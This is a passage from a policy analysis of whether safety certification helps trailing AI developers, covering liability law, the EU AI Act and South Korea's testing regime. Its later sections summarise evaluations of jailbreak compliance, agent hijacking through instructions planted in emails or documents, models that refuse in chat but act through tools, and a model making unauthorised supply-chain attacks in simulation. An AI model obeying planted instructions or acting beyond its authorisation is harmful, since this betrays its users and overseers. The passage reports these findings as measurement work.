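Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose owners do not pay when a caller commits fraud. AI developers could be held liable for their users' misuse, because courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen a harm, and almost any misuse of a general-purpose AI is foreseeable in some sense. Lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however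 small its part in the harm. Only about half of the money that defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

The main objection to protecting certified developers from lawsuits is that the threat of being sued gives them a reason to be careful. Ball's certifiers would also compete for customers, which could push them to lower their standards. Ball would let the commission cancel a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified and so give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But a commission may hesitate to punish careful companies for a competitor's failure, especially if those companies include some of the country's largest AI developers. TRUSTe hardly ever revoked its privacy seals, even though far less was at stake.

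Ball designed the proposal for frontier developers, and they would probably gain most from it. Suppose that lawsuits over misuse cost a developer an average of 10 cents per user per year, and that certification costs $2 million a year. A company with 500 million users would save $50 million in legal costs. One with 5 million users would save only $500,000, so it would lose money by taking part. A developer would need 20 million users to break even. A small developer might still join because it fears a single ruinous verdict. Ball would also allow certifiers that specialize in start-ups or open-weight models, and these certifiers might charge less.

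The shield also protects only the developer. A hospital that buys a certified model would still be liable for its own mistakes, so the shield gives it no direct reason to choose that model. Ball expects a "quasi-government certification" to improve a developer's reputation with companies in regulated industries. If so, the certification would attract customers the same way any other credible certificate does.

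#### California and Connecticut

A California bill, SB 813, would have gone further than Ball. The original version made certification a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The defence covered companies using a certified system as well as its developer. This would have given business buyers a strong reason to prefer certified products, but it would also have made it harder for people harmed by those products to get compensation.

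*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, describes a company that buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The company would even have a reason not to look for problems, since its findings might be used to show that it had acted intentionally. The analysis also notes that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

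Legislators weakened the protection in stages. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could try to rebut. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed this presumption too. Under the law the governor signed in September 2026, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state has until January 2028 to set criteria for the auditors. It must also announce that publishing the criteria does not endorse any AI system, which makes the scheme less useful for marketing.

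Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), enacted in May 2026, created a pilot. From July 2027 to June 2030, the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organisations to assess AI models. Developers do not have to take part.

Each organisation must name the risks it will cover and propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, with measurable targets. The department then agrees minimum standards with it. The organisation must also have a procedure for reassessing a verified model and, if necessary, suspending its verification when the developer materially changes the model, such as by altering its training data or intended use. This addresses the problem of certificates going out of date. But because there could be up to five definitions of acceptable risk, two verified models may have passed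 quite different tests.

A verified developer can use its verification as evidence if a private party sues it for personal injury or property damage. The case must concern a risk that the verification covered, and the developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. The evidence does not create a presumption in the developer's favour, and it is inadmissible in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency. The pilot can cover harm to privacy, but verification for privacy may not help a developer in a privacy lawsuit, because the evidence is admissible only in cases about personal injury or property damage.

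Fathom calls this "a meaningful market incentive", but it may add little to what courts already do. California's trial lawyers made this point about SB 813, saying that a company can already argue it was careful because it followed a good industry standard. If a jury would have heard about a respected safety evaluation anyway, Connecticut is offering developers very little in return for the cost of being verified.

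The table shows how much each version would help a certified or audited developer in court, starting with the strongest protection.

| Scheme | Effect in court |
|---|---|
| SB 813, original version | Complete defence to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| Ball's proposal | No tort liability for other people's misuse, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
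| SB 813, as amended in April 2025 | Presumption that the developer took due care |
| SB 813, as enacted | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Connecticut's pilot | Verification is admissible in some private lawsuits |

Neither state enacted the shield that would have made certification most valuable to developers. More states may follow. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was looking for sponsors elsewhere, and Virginia has agreed to study the idea. Connecticut will evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, which should show whether developers think even this modest benefit is worth paying for.

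### Permission to sell in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act makes conformity assessment a condition of selling "high-risk" AI systems. These include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

A provider must first set up procedures for managing quality and risk. It documents the system and checks it against the Act's requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Most providers must also register the system in an EU database. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

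For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself, and no outside body certifies the result. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside assessor if the provider has not fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in medical devices and other regulated products goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve an outside body. A CE mark on a recruitment tool may therefore mean only that its maker has declared it compliant. A developer that wanted to stand out could pay for an independent assessment, but customers might not notice the difference.

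The Act was originally due to apply these requirements from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Until those dates, rivals can sell without the assessment, so a developer that finishes early gains practice and perhaps a selling point, but no legal advantage.

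Once the requirements apply, providers will need an assessment to sell legally. Assessed providers will win more business than before only if enough rivals leave the market or arrive late. Large American companies have strong reasons to comply and the staff to do it, so the rivals that drop out may well be small European ones.

A company that supplies only a general-purpose language model does not need a CE mark for it. The EU AI Act has separate rules for such models and makes the provider of the high-risk system, such as the maker of a recruitment tool, responsible for the conformity assessment. That provider needs detailed information about the model inside its product. A trailing developer could compete by giving small customers better documentation and more help than a frontier developer does. Customers might value this more than a certificate because it would reduce the work they must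 do to comply with the law.

### Buying domestic is not the same as buying certified

Governments also favour domestic developers for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2026 the United States restricted access to Anthropic's models, which gave other countries a reason to buy from their own developers, because a foreign government could cut off a service that their hospitals, banks or ministries relied on.

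A safety certificate does not reduce the risk that a foreign government will cut off access to a model. If a French ministry wants a model that Washington cannot switch off, a French model running on French computers meets this need with or without a certificate, while an American model may not, even if it has passed every available safety test. An open-weight model that the ministry has already downloaded would also keep working, whatever country it came from.

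If the ministry then buys a certified French model, the sale is weak evidence of the certificate's value. A fairer test is whether certified domestic developers win more contracts than uncertified domestic ones, or whether buyers choose a certified foreign model over an uncertified domestic one.

Governments often combine promoting safety with favouring domestic companies. A rule that favours "trustworthy" AI but recognises only a national certifier may in practice be a preference for domestic companies. Such a rule could still help a trailing developer at home, but other countries can favour their own developers too. For example, a certificate that wins a non-American developer contracts from its own government would not overcome the US General Services Administration's preference for American models.

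## What has happened in South Korea, where the argument is being tried?

South Korea has almost all the conditions the argument depends on: developers that trail the frontier, a private certificate for individual models, a state institute that tests AI, and a law that gives certified products priority with public buyers in high-stakes uses. It also has good reason to seek an advantage other than capability. Nam (2026), in *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI*, reports an estimate by Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity scholar, that the United States has 50% of the world's capacity to develop frontier models, China 40% and all other countries together 10%. The figures are one expert's guess, but they suggest how much catching up a Korean company would have to do to win on capability alone.

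### Who says safety can be an export strength

The Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper, held a round table on the subject on 1 October 2026. Jung (2026) reports in *한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야* that the participants thought Korean companies should use safety and trust to stand out in world markets, rather than treat them only as compliance. They called this "moral leadership" in AI. At least three of the five guests would benefit if others agreed.

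| Guest | Position | Interest in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Jin-soo | AI policy official, Ministry of Science and ICT | The ministry promotes Korean AI and administers the AI Basic Act |
| Kwon Soon-il | Executive, Upstage | Upstage develops and sells language models |
| Kim Se-yeop | Chief executive, Selectstar | Selectstar sells AI testing |
| Ko Hak-soo | Law professor, Seoul National University | No obvious commercial interest |
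| Byun Soon-yong | Ethics professor, Seoul National University of Education | No obvious commercial interest |

Selectstar tests companies' AI services for weaknesses, as Jung (2026) describes in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*, an article in the same newspaper series. The title of the series' last part translates roughly as "Safety is AI competitiveness", so the host had a view of its own. No participant represented a bank, a hospital or a foreign customer.

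Support from Upstage would count for more than support from Selectstar, because Upstage would have to pay for the testing that Selectstar sells. But Seo (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*, reports that on the same day Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, told a government seminar that Korea should first develop AI capable of improving itself and only then consider slowing down and adding safeguards in line with global trends. This view is compatible with such support, but Upstage evidently does not regard safety as a substitute for a better model.

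Officials make the export argument more briefly. Vice Minister Ryu of the science ministry said at a public event that competitiveness in the AI era depends on trust in technology, according to Digital Today. Kim Myung-joo, director of the state's AI Safety Institute, has said that safety can be the key to the country's sustainable competitiveness, Venture Square reports. In these remarks, neither official said which customers would pay for safety or how much capability those customers would give up for it.

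Kim Myung-joo also suggests that the United States and China may one day need a third country to inspect their most important AI systems, because they cannot easily inspect each other's. Kim would like Korea to volunteer, but calls this a hope for now, because Korea would first need frontier technology and stronger evaluation skills (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). In August 2026 Kim told the British officials who coordinate an international evaluation network that Korea would join evaluations run jointly by several countries' institutes.

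Park Ji-hwan, who runs an AI-reliability company called ThinkforBL, proposes a more modest route: Korea could apply international standards in its factories and public services, report what fails, and earn a say in how others revise them. Doctors settled on the blood pressure at which to start treatment only after long clinical experience, and Park thinks AI standards need the same kind of trial. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at the state-funded institute ETRI, cautions that the standards OpenAI and Anthropic propose don't gain authority just by being written down. Issuing a Korean certificate likewise doesn't give it authority with a foreign buyer who has never heard of it.

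If Korea became a trusted evaluator, Korean testing firms would probably gain more than Korean developers, because OpenAI or Alibaba could also get a favourable report from Seoul and would have better models to sell with it.

Kim Myung-joo's other aim would help exporters more directly. In a November interview, Kim said the institute wanted other countries to accept Korean safety results, so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in each market (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). The institute plans to align its criteria and methods with those of major countries, but it has not yet secured their acceptance of its results.

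### What the AI Basic Act gives to certified products

The AI Basic Act and the decree that supplies its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The purposes listed in the Act's first article include strengthening national competitiveness through basic rules for sound development and trust, in the translation CSET published as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

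Two later articles could bring sales to developers that prove their products are safe. Article 30 covers certification and Article 35 covers impact assessment, according to the official table of contents (Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], 2026). Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano explain in *Korea's New AI Law* that providers of "high-impact" AI should try to get their products inspected and certified in advance, and that users should give priority to tested and certified systems. The Act itself places this second duty on public bodies.

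Similarly, under Article 35, companies that build high-impact AI into a product must try to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand, and government buyers must give priority to products that have been assessed this way, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* describes the duty in the same terms.

High-impact AI includes systems used in energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils, among other areas. It also includes systems that public bodies use in decisions about individuals, such as whether someone qualifies for a service. A city therefore has to consider certified products first when it buys AI to screen benefit claims, but probably not when it buys a chatbot to summarise meetings.

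For a trailing developer, these clauses have several weaknesses:

- **The priority has no fixed weight.** Lee-Makiyama and colleagues note that the Act does not explicitly require anyone to use a certified system. A buyer could treat the certificate as a tie-breaker, which would not help a developer whose model scores well below the leader's.
- **Sellers face no fine for going without a certificate.** The fines that Lee-Makiyama and colleagues list, of up to 30 million won (about €21,500), are for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative or disobeying a corrective order.
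- **A company can earn priority without a certificate.** The impact assessment is the company's own task, and it concerns fundamental rights. A product could qualify without anyone having tested whether it resists misuse.
- **Foreign developers can qualify too.** The International Trade Administration already advises American companies to assess their compliance before launching in Korea.

The Act allows private certificates. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says it supports verification and certification by AI-related organisations, which could include TTA, the standards body that issues the CAT certificate. A public buyer would still have to check what a particular CAT certificate covered.

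The clauses have been in force for less than eleven months, and the legal summaries explain the duties but give no examples of purchases that the clauses decided. Some of the data needed to find such purchases exists. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea needs AI-ready ontology, should not end with developing models* that the office of Lee Jun-seok, a member of the National Assembly, has converted data on 1.05 million products and 2.8 million orders from the state's Public Procurement Service into a form suitable for AI analysis. Lee's office used the data to look for signs of misuse. Researchers could use similar records to compare sales of certified and uncertified AI products before and after January 2026.

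The closest thing to an example is at the National Assembly, where Kim Myung-joo says the AI Safety Institute took part in an assessment before the Assembly started using AI. At least one public body has therefore wanted safety evidence in advance, though Kim did not say whether the results affected its choice of supplier.

### How Kakao's models scored

Kakao, which runs Korea's most popular messaging app, has the best-known safety results of any Korean developer. In December 2025 the science ministry published its first safety evaluation of a domestic model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that the model scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3.

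This official evaluation carries more weight than a company's own test, but it compared Kanana with models about a year and a half old (Mistral 0.3 from May 2024 and Llama 3.1 from July 2024). Beating them did not show that Kanana was safer than the models Meta and Mistral were offering by then, let alone the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The ministry also wanted to build up Korea's own testing skills, an aim unrelated to helping buyers choose.

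In August 2026 Kakao published results for two much smaller models designed for mobile devices, Kanana-2-1.3B and Kanana-2-3B, which have 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* gives their overall scores alongside those of similarly sized models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families.

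| Size class | Kanana-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Kakao tested its Kanana-2 models on AssurAI, a Korean-language benchmark it had developed with TTA and the university KAIST. AssurAI has 9,560 items in 35 risk categories, which Kakao grouped under five headings, such as violence and illegal activities. Another AI model graded the answers against set criteria. Kim Hyun-ah (2026), in *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment*, reports that the larger Kanana-2 beat its competitors on sexual content and child protection and on violations of rights, while the smaller one did well on crime.

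The lead over Qwen is substantial, but the smaller model's lead over Gemma is only 0.02. Whether chance could explain that depends on how many items Kakao used. If each answer was scored as pass or fail, using all 9,560 items would give a margin of error of about 0.013 on the difference, so the lead would probably be real. But AssurAI also includes image and audio items, and Kakao tested these models on text. If only a quarter of the items applied, the margin would be about 0.027, and the two models could be equally safe.

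A bigger concern is that Kakao helped build the benchmark, chose the competitors, ran the evaluation on its own platform and published the result. AssurAI was finished months before the models came out, so Kakao could have trained Kanana-2 on similar questions. There is no sign that it did, but an outsider cannot rule it out. A certificate should replace this kind of first-party assurance.

A bank also cannot learn from the comparison how a Kakao model would fare against the leaders. Google is a frontier developer, but Gemma is its family of small open models. Kanana-2's results could help Kakao win users who want a small model that works in Korean, a market in which its rivals are also far less capable than frontier models.

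A Korean test has one advantage at home. Kim Myung-joo points out that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a good score abroad may not reassure a Korean hospital or school. AssurAI also covers risks specific to Korean society. A domestic developer may understand these better than a foreign one, and a certificate could show customers that it does. But a foreign customer whose staff don't use Korean has little reason to value the certificate, so this argument is stronger for the home market than for exports.

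### Who does the testing

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*. The institute has no legal channel for receiving unreleased models. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take part in pre-release evaluations by the American government, and the British institute has used a simulated company network to test an OpenAI model before release.

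This makes it hard for a Korean developer to be first with independent results. The leaders' models may already have been evaluated by a foreign government when they arrive, while the domestic model has to wait for an evaluation. Practice may be changing, since by November Kim Myung-joo was describing an assessment at Kakao before the company put AI to use. But Kim still named access to models before release as a problem to solve, and said companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test.

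The ministry told Money Today that Korea leads in publishing results, because governments very rarely evaluate commercial models and make the findings public. That claim is hard to accept, because the American government published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, three months before Korea's first report on Kanana, and evaluated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026.

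The institute also has very few people. Its evaluation office has seven staff, six who test models and one who handles law and rules (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). The table compares the institute with its foreign counterparts, though countries may count staff differently. Most of the figures come from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker who wants the institute to have more resources and independence.

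| Country | Evaluation staff | Planned staff | Budget (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 | Not stated | 8.9 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 this year, about 200 later | Over 80 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | 23.2 |
| United Kingdom | Over 100 technical staff | Not stated | 121.6 |

If six evaluators split 42 models evenly, each has seven to test in under two years. That is feasible with standard sets of questions, but more probing tests take much longer. Kim Myung-joo explains that to assess an AI agent, testers must watch it use several tools to finish a task in a simulated environment, and that to test for cyberattacks, they must follow how it tries to find a weakness and break into a system. Both kinds of test need repeated runs and a lot of computing power.

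The institute has five servers with the necessary graphics processors, two of them rented. Lee's office says these are too few to test models with trillions of parameters thoroughly. Small models like Kanana-2 need far less computing power, so the institute is better equipped to test Korea's small models than the largest open-weight ones from abroad. It can query a closed American model on the developer's servers, but only on the developer's terms. The advocates' argument depends on comparing domestic models with the leading ones, which the institute is least equipped to test.

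Foreign buyers may also question the institute's independence. It is part of ETRI, the state-funded research body, and Lee wants to give it legal independence and control of its own budget and appointments. The institute supplies evidence for companies and the government to act on as they choose, and has no power to approve or block a release. Kim Myung-joo does not think the institute can do everything and wants specialist private firms to take on particular risks, such as chemical weapons or addiction among teenagers. That would add capacity but bring back the problem of certifiers who depend on fees from the companies they examine.

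### Has anyone bought because of it?

Kakao's announcement of the Kanana-2 scores, as reported by The Asia Business Daily and Kim Hyun-ah, contains no customer or sales figures. The models are free to download, so there is no price premium to measure, but downloads could provide a rough test. Kakao released the models on 28 July 2026 on Hugging Face, which displays download counts, and published the safety results on 18 August. If downloads rose after 18 August relative to those of similar new models, the scores may have helped, though any press coverage could have had the same effect.

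In July, Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential adviser on AI, recommended the Kanana-2 models to anyone who needed a small, fast agent that handles a lot of Korean text. Ha praised how efficiently they process Korean and called them competitive in their class. The recommendation didn't cite safety results. They weren't out yet, so the omission means little, but Ha evidently thought the models had a selling point without them.

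KT's CAT certificate is no more conclusive, since the company announced it together with strong capability results. LG Uplus, another telecoms company, instead tries to win users' trust by using technology to block voice phishing and other abuse. A director of its AI laboratory presented this strategy, called "Assured Intelligence", at the event where Kim Myung-joo spoke. Safety may be easier to sell this way than through a certificate, because blocking fraudulent calls is part of what the product does and customers can see why it is useful.

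Other countries do not yet accept Korean results, so an exporter has to pay for a second evaluation abroad or hope that customers will trust the first. The Korean experience so far supports the premise that a trailing developer can obtain respectable safety results, but not yet the more important premise that buyers will choose its models because of them.

### What the government pays for

The South Korean government promotes the country's AI industry and is its largest backer. Its spending shows that it thinks the industry lacks models that perform nearly as well as the world's best. Its national foundation model project aims for models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. The government chose five teams for the project in August 2025 and has since cut the number to three. It also has a separate frontier AI programme worth 4.7 trillion won.

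Kim Myung-joo says the AI Safety Institute carried out the national project's safety evaluation, so safety played some part, but how much it counted is less clear. In the first round of cuts, in January 2026, the ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' assessments. Safety was not a separate category, though judges could consider it under any of the three. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the best-known entrants, because it found the company's model insufficiently independent of foreign technology, so domestic origin was evidently a firm requirement.

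The frontier programme's budget is about 530 times the institute's budget for this year. Even if the government spread the money over five years, it would be spending over 100 times as much annually. A large gap is to be expected, because models cost far more to train than to test. Wilson estimates that training Google's Gemini cost about 800 times as much as a good set of pre-release tests. The shortage of evaluators is harder to justify, because doubling a team of six would cost very little next to 4.7 trillion won. A legal channel for testing unreleased models would cost even less.

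Officials present capability and safety as compatible goals. The October seminar where Upstage's chief executive spoke was a response to warnings from the heads of American AI companies that AI could advance beyond human control. Ha Jung-woo, by then vice chair of the presidential AI strategy committee, called safe frontier capability "a necessity, not an option" for a country that wants to be among the top three in AI, according to Seo. *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (Park, 2026) describes the committee's plan as building frontier models while strengthening verification and control even faster. Lee Han-ul, an executive at the AI security company AIM Intelligence, also urged Korea to develop its own ability to evaluate and control models.

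Pursuing both makes commercial sense. In the earlier example, where the trailing model was worth 80 to the leader's 100, a buyer chose the certified model only if an incident would cost more than 500. If the trailing model were worth 95, that threshold would fall to 125, and many more buyers would prefer the certified model. A score of 95% on benchmarks may not mean 95% of the value, but certification is still worth more to a developer that is only slightly behind. The 95% target is therefore consistent with competing on safety, although it is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety can make up for a large gap.

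Not everyone in Korean politics wants to compete on safety. At the Korea Times round table, Lee Jun-seok proposed an AI city at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the west coast, where companies could test technologies under relaxed rules. Lim Jong-in argued for keeping domestic models for sensitive uses such as national security and cybersecurity. His argument, which became stronger after the United States restricted access to Anthropic's models in June, supports buying domestic models whether or not they are certified.

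## Can a certificate show that a less capable model is safer?

If buyers start choosing AI by its certificates, the certificates will mislead them unless the certified models are safer. Whether a certificate shows this depends largely on what the certifier measured. A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone do harm, such as breaking into a company's network. A safeguard test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests and resists manipulation, and a reliability test measures how often it makes mistakes. A model can pass a dangerous-capability test just by being weak. Weakness doesn't make it more reliable, though, and a weak model's safeguards may also be worse than a leading model's.

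### Safe because it is weak

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether three OpenAI models with their safeguards off could break into a hardened simulated company network (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The oldest model failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). That makes it look the least dangerous of the three, but a buyer cannot tell from a test run without safeguards whether the model would refuse to help a hacker.

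Kimi K3, a Chinese model tested by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the difference between skill and restraint more clearly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In 41 other tasks, K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and it completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten.

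CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both kinds of test for another Chinese model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 against leading US models | GLM-5.2 against other Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack skills | Lower | Probably higher |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more of them | Answered fewer of them |
| Resistance to hijacking | Lower | Probably higher |

Hijacking means planting instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. GLM-5.2 was less dangerous than the American models in one respect but less well protected in the other two. It was more capable and better protected than its Chinese rivals. It refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved developing an exploit without a stated malicious purpose.

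CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found a much wider gap in safeguards. NIST, which houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

A pass based on low capability also expires quickly. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models match the cyber skills of frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A trailing developer that keeps improving its model will lose this kind of pass. It will then need safeguards, which users can remove if the developer publishes the model's weights.

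Nor does a pass on dangerous capability help a typical buyer much, since most of the harm it concerns would fall on other people.

### Do safety scores rise or fall with capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared the safety and capability scores of 26 chat models. It combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, ranked the models by it, and checked how closely that ranking matched the ranking from each safety test. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model.

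| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (three tests) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A trailing developer would tend to do badly on the tests in the first two rows and well on those in the last two, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. A trailing developer can do something similar by presenting a lack of capability as safety.

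The models in that study are now old, and the pattern has not been consistent since. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, then expanded the panel to 41. They measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original panel | Expanded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | +0.60 | Not repeated |
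| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

Capability predicted fairly well whether a model would do its job, but not whether it would behave safely. The changes between panels could be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test, so even the direction of the relationship between capability and safety is uncertain.

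A larger set of attacks gave a similar result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against the most robust model to 8.5% against the least robust. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success was not statistically significant. Attacks on two models with nearly the same capability score succeeded 4.8% and 8.5% of the time.

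*PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026) is an exception. It tested agents on long computer tasks and found that stronger models were generally safer, especially among proprietary models.

A model's safety may depend more on who built it than on how capable it is. Seven developers had at least three models each in Wang and colleagues' expanded panel. After adjusting for capability, differences between these developers accounted for about a third of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort as the other to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. Developers can evidently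 improve safeguards quickly when they work on them, although UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested.

These results are encouraging for trailing developers because they don't rule out a weaker model having better safeguards than the leader's. A certificate to that effect could therefore be true. But a certifier would have to test the safeguards directly, since a model's capability is a poor guide to them.

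### When failure looks like safety

Some tests of safeguards also give models higher safety scores for being less capable. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, gives a model harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes. A failed attempt counts as safe. Suppose one model attempts every task but fails 80% of them, while another refuses 70% and completes the rest. The first would score higher for safety, at 0.8 compared with 0.7.

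This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of 18 models, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89. But it did very badly on two other safety tests. It was second worst at resisting planted instructions, and when it judged records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless.

The scoring of that last benchmark, R-Judge, has a different flaw. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would therefore catch 100% of the unsafe ones and be right 52.7% of the time, for a score of

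2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

That would beat five of the 21 real models, all of which can tell safe from unsafe to some extent. A certifier who relied on this score could pass a model that made no distinction between the two.

Other studies have also found that failure can look like safety. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) found that some models that seemed safe had failed to understand the harmful request. *SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents on software projects, reports that DeepSeek-V3 behaved harmfully less often than the newer V3.2 (72.4% against 79.6%), but also more often failed to find a way to do the task (26.1% against 13.8%).

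Certifiers can avoid this by counting refusals and failures separately, or by leaving failures out. *LPS-Bench* leaves out runs where the agent could not carry out the task, which may partly explain why capable models looked safer there. But a buyer who sees only the remaining runs can't tell how often the agent fails, which a hospital or bank also needs to know.

### A new service or version needs a new test

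A model can behave differently once a company builds a service on it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare how models responded in conversation with what they did when they could use software tools to take actions. Models sometimes refused a request in words but carried it out through a tool, in the worst cases for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. A certificate based on chat tests would badly overstate the safety of an agent that can move money or change medical records.

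Yifan Jia, who runs the Singapore testing company AIDX, also says in Jung (2026), *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'*, that a safe model does not guarantee a safe service. AIDX's customers choose a particular model and version to test, and the tests come from a database of about 10,000 cases. Jia has a commercial reason to want separate tests for every service, but the evidence on tool use supports the claim.

A model's safety can depend on a single setting. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested agents that act in the physical world. Attempts to make GPT-6 Astra act unsafely succeeded 72% of the time at a low reasoning setting, 75% at medium and 94% at high. A developer could therefore pass a test using the low setting, then sell the model set to high.

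A newer version of a model can do better or worse on safety tests than the one before it. UK AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. By contrast, when Dziemian and colleagues reused attacks that had worked on at least one model in their competition, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A certificate issued for an older version can therefore overstate or understate the safety of the current one.

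A useful certificate would name the model's version, settings, tools and any filters around it. These details matter particularly when comparing open-weight models with closed ones. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It warns that results from the service run by the model's developer, Z.ai, might differ. The comparison suits a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and adds nothing to it, but a company that buys access from Z.ai would need a test of that service.

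### Who chooses the test?

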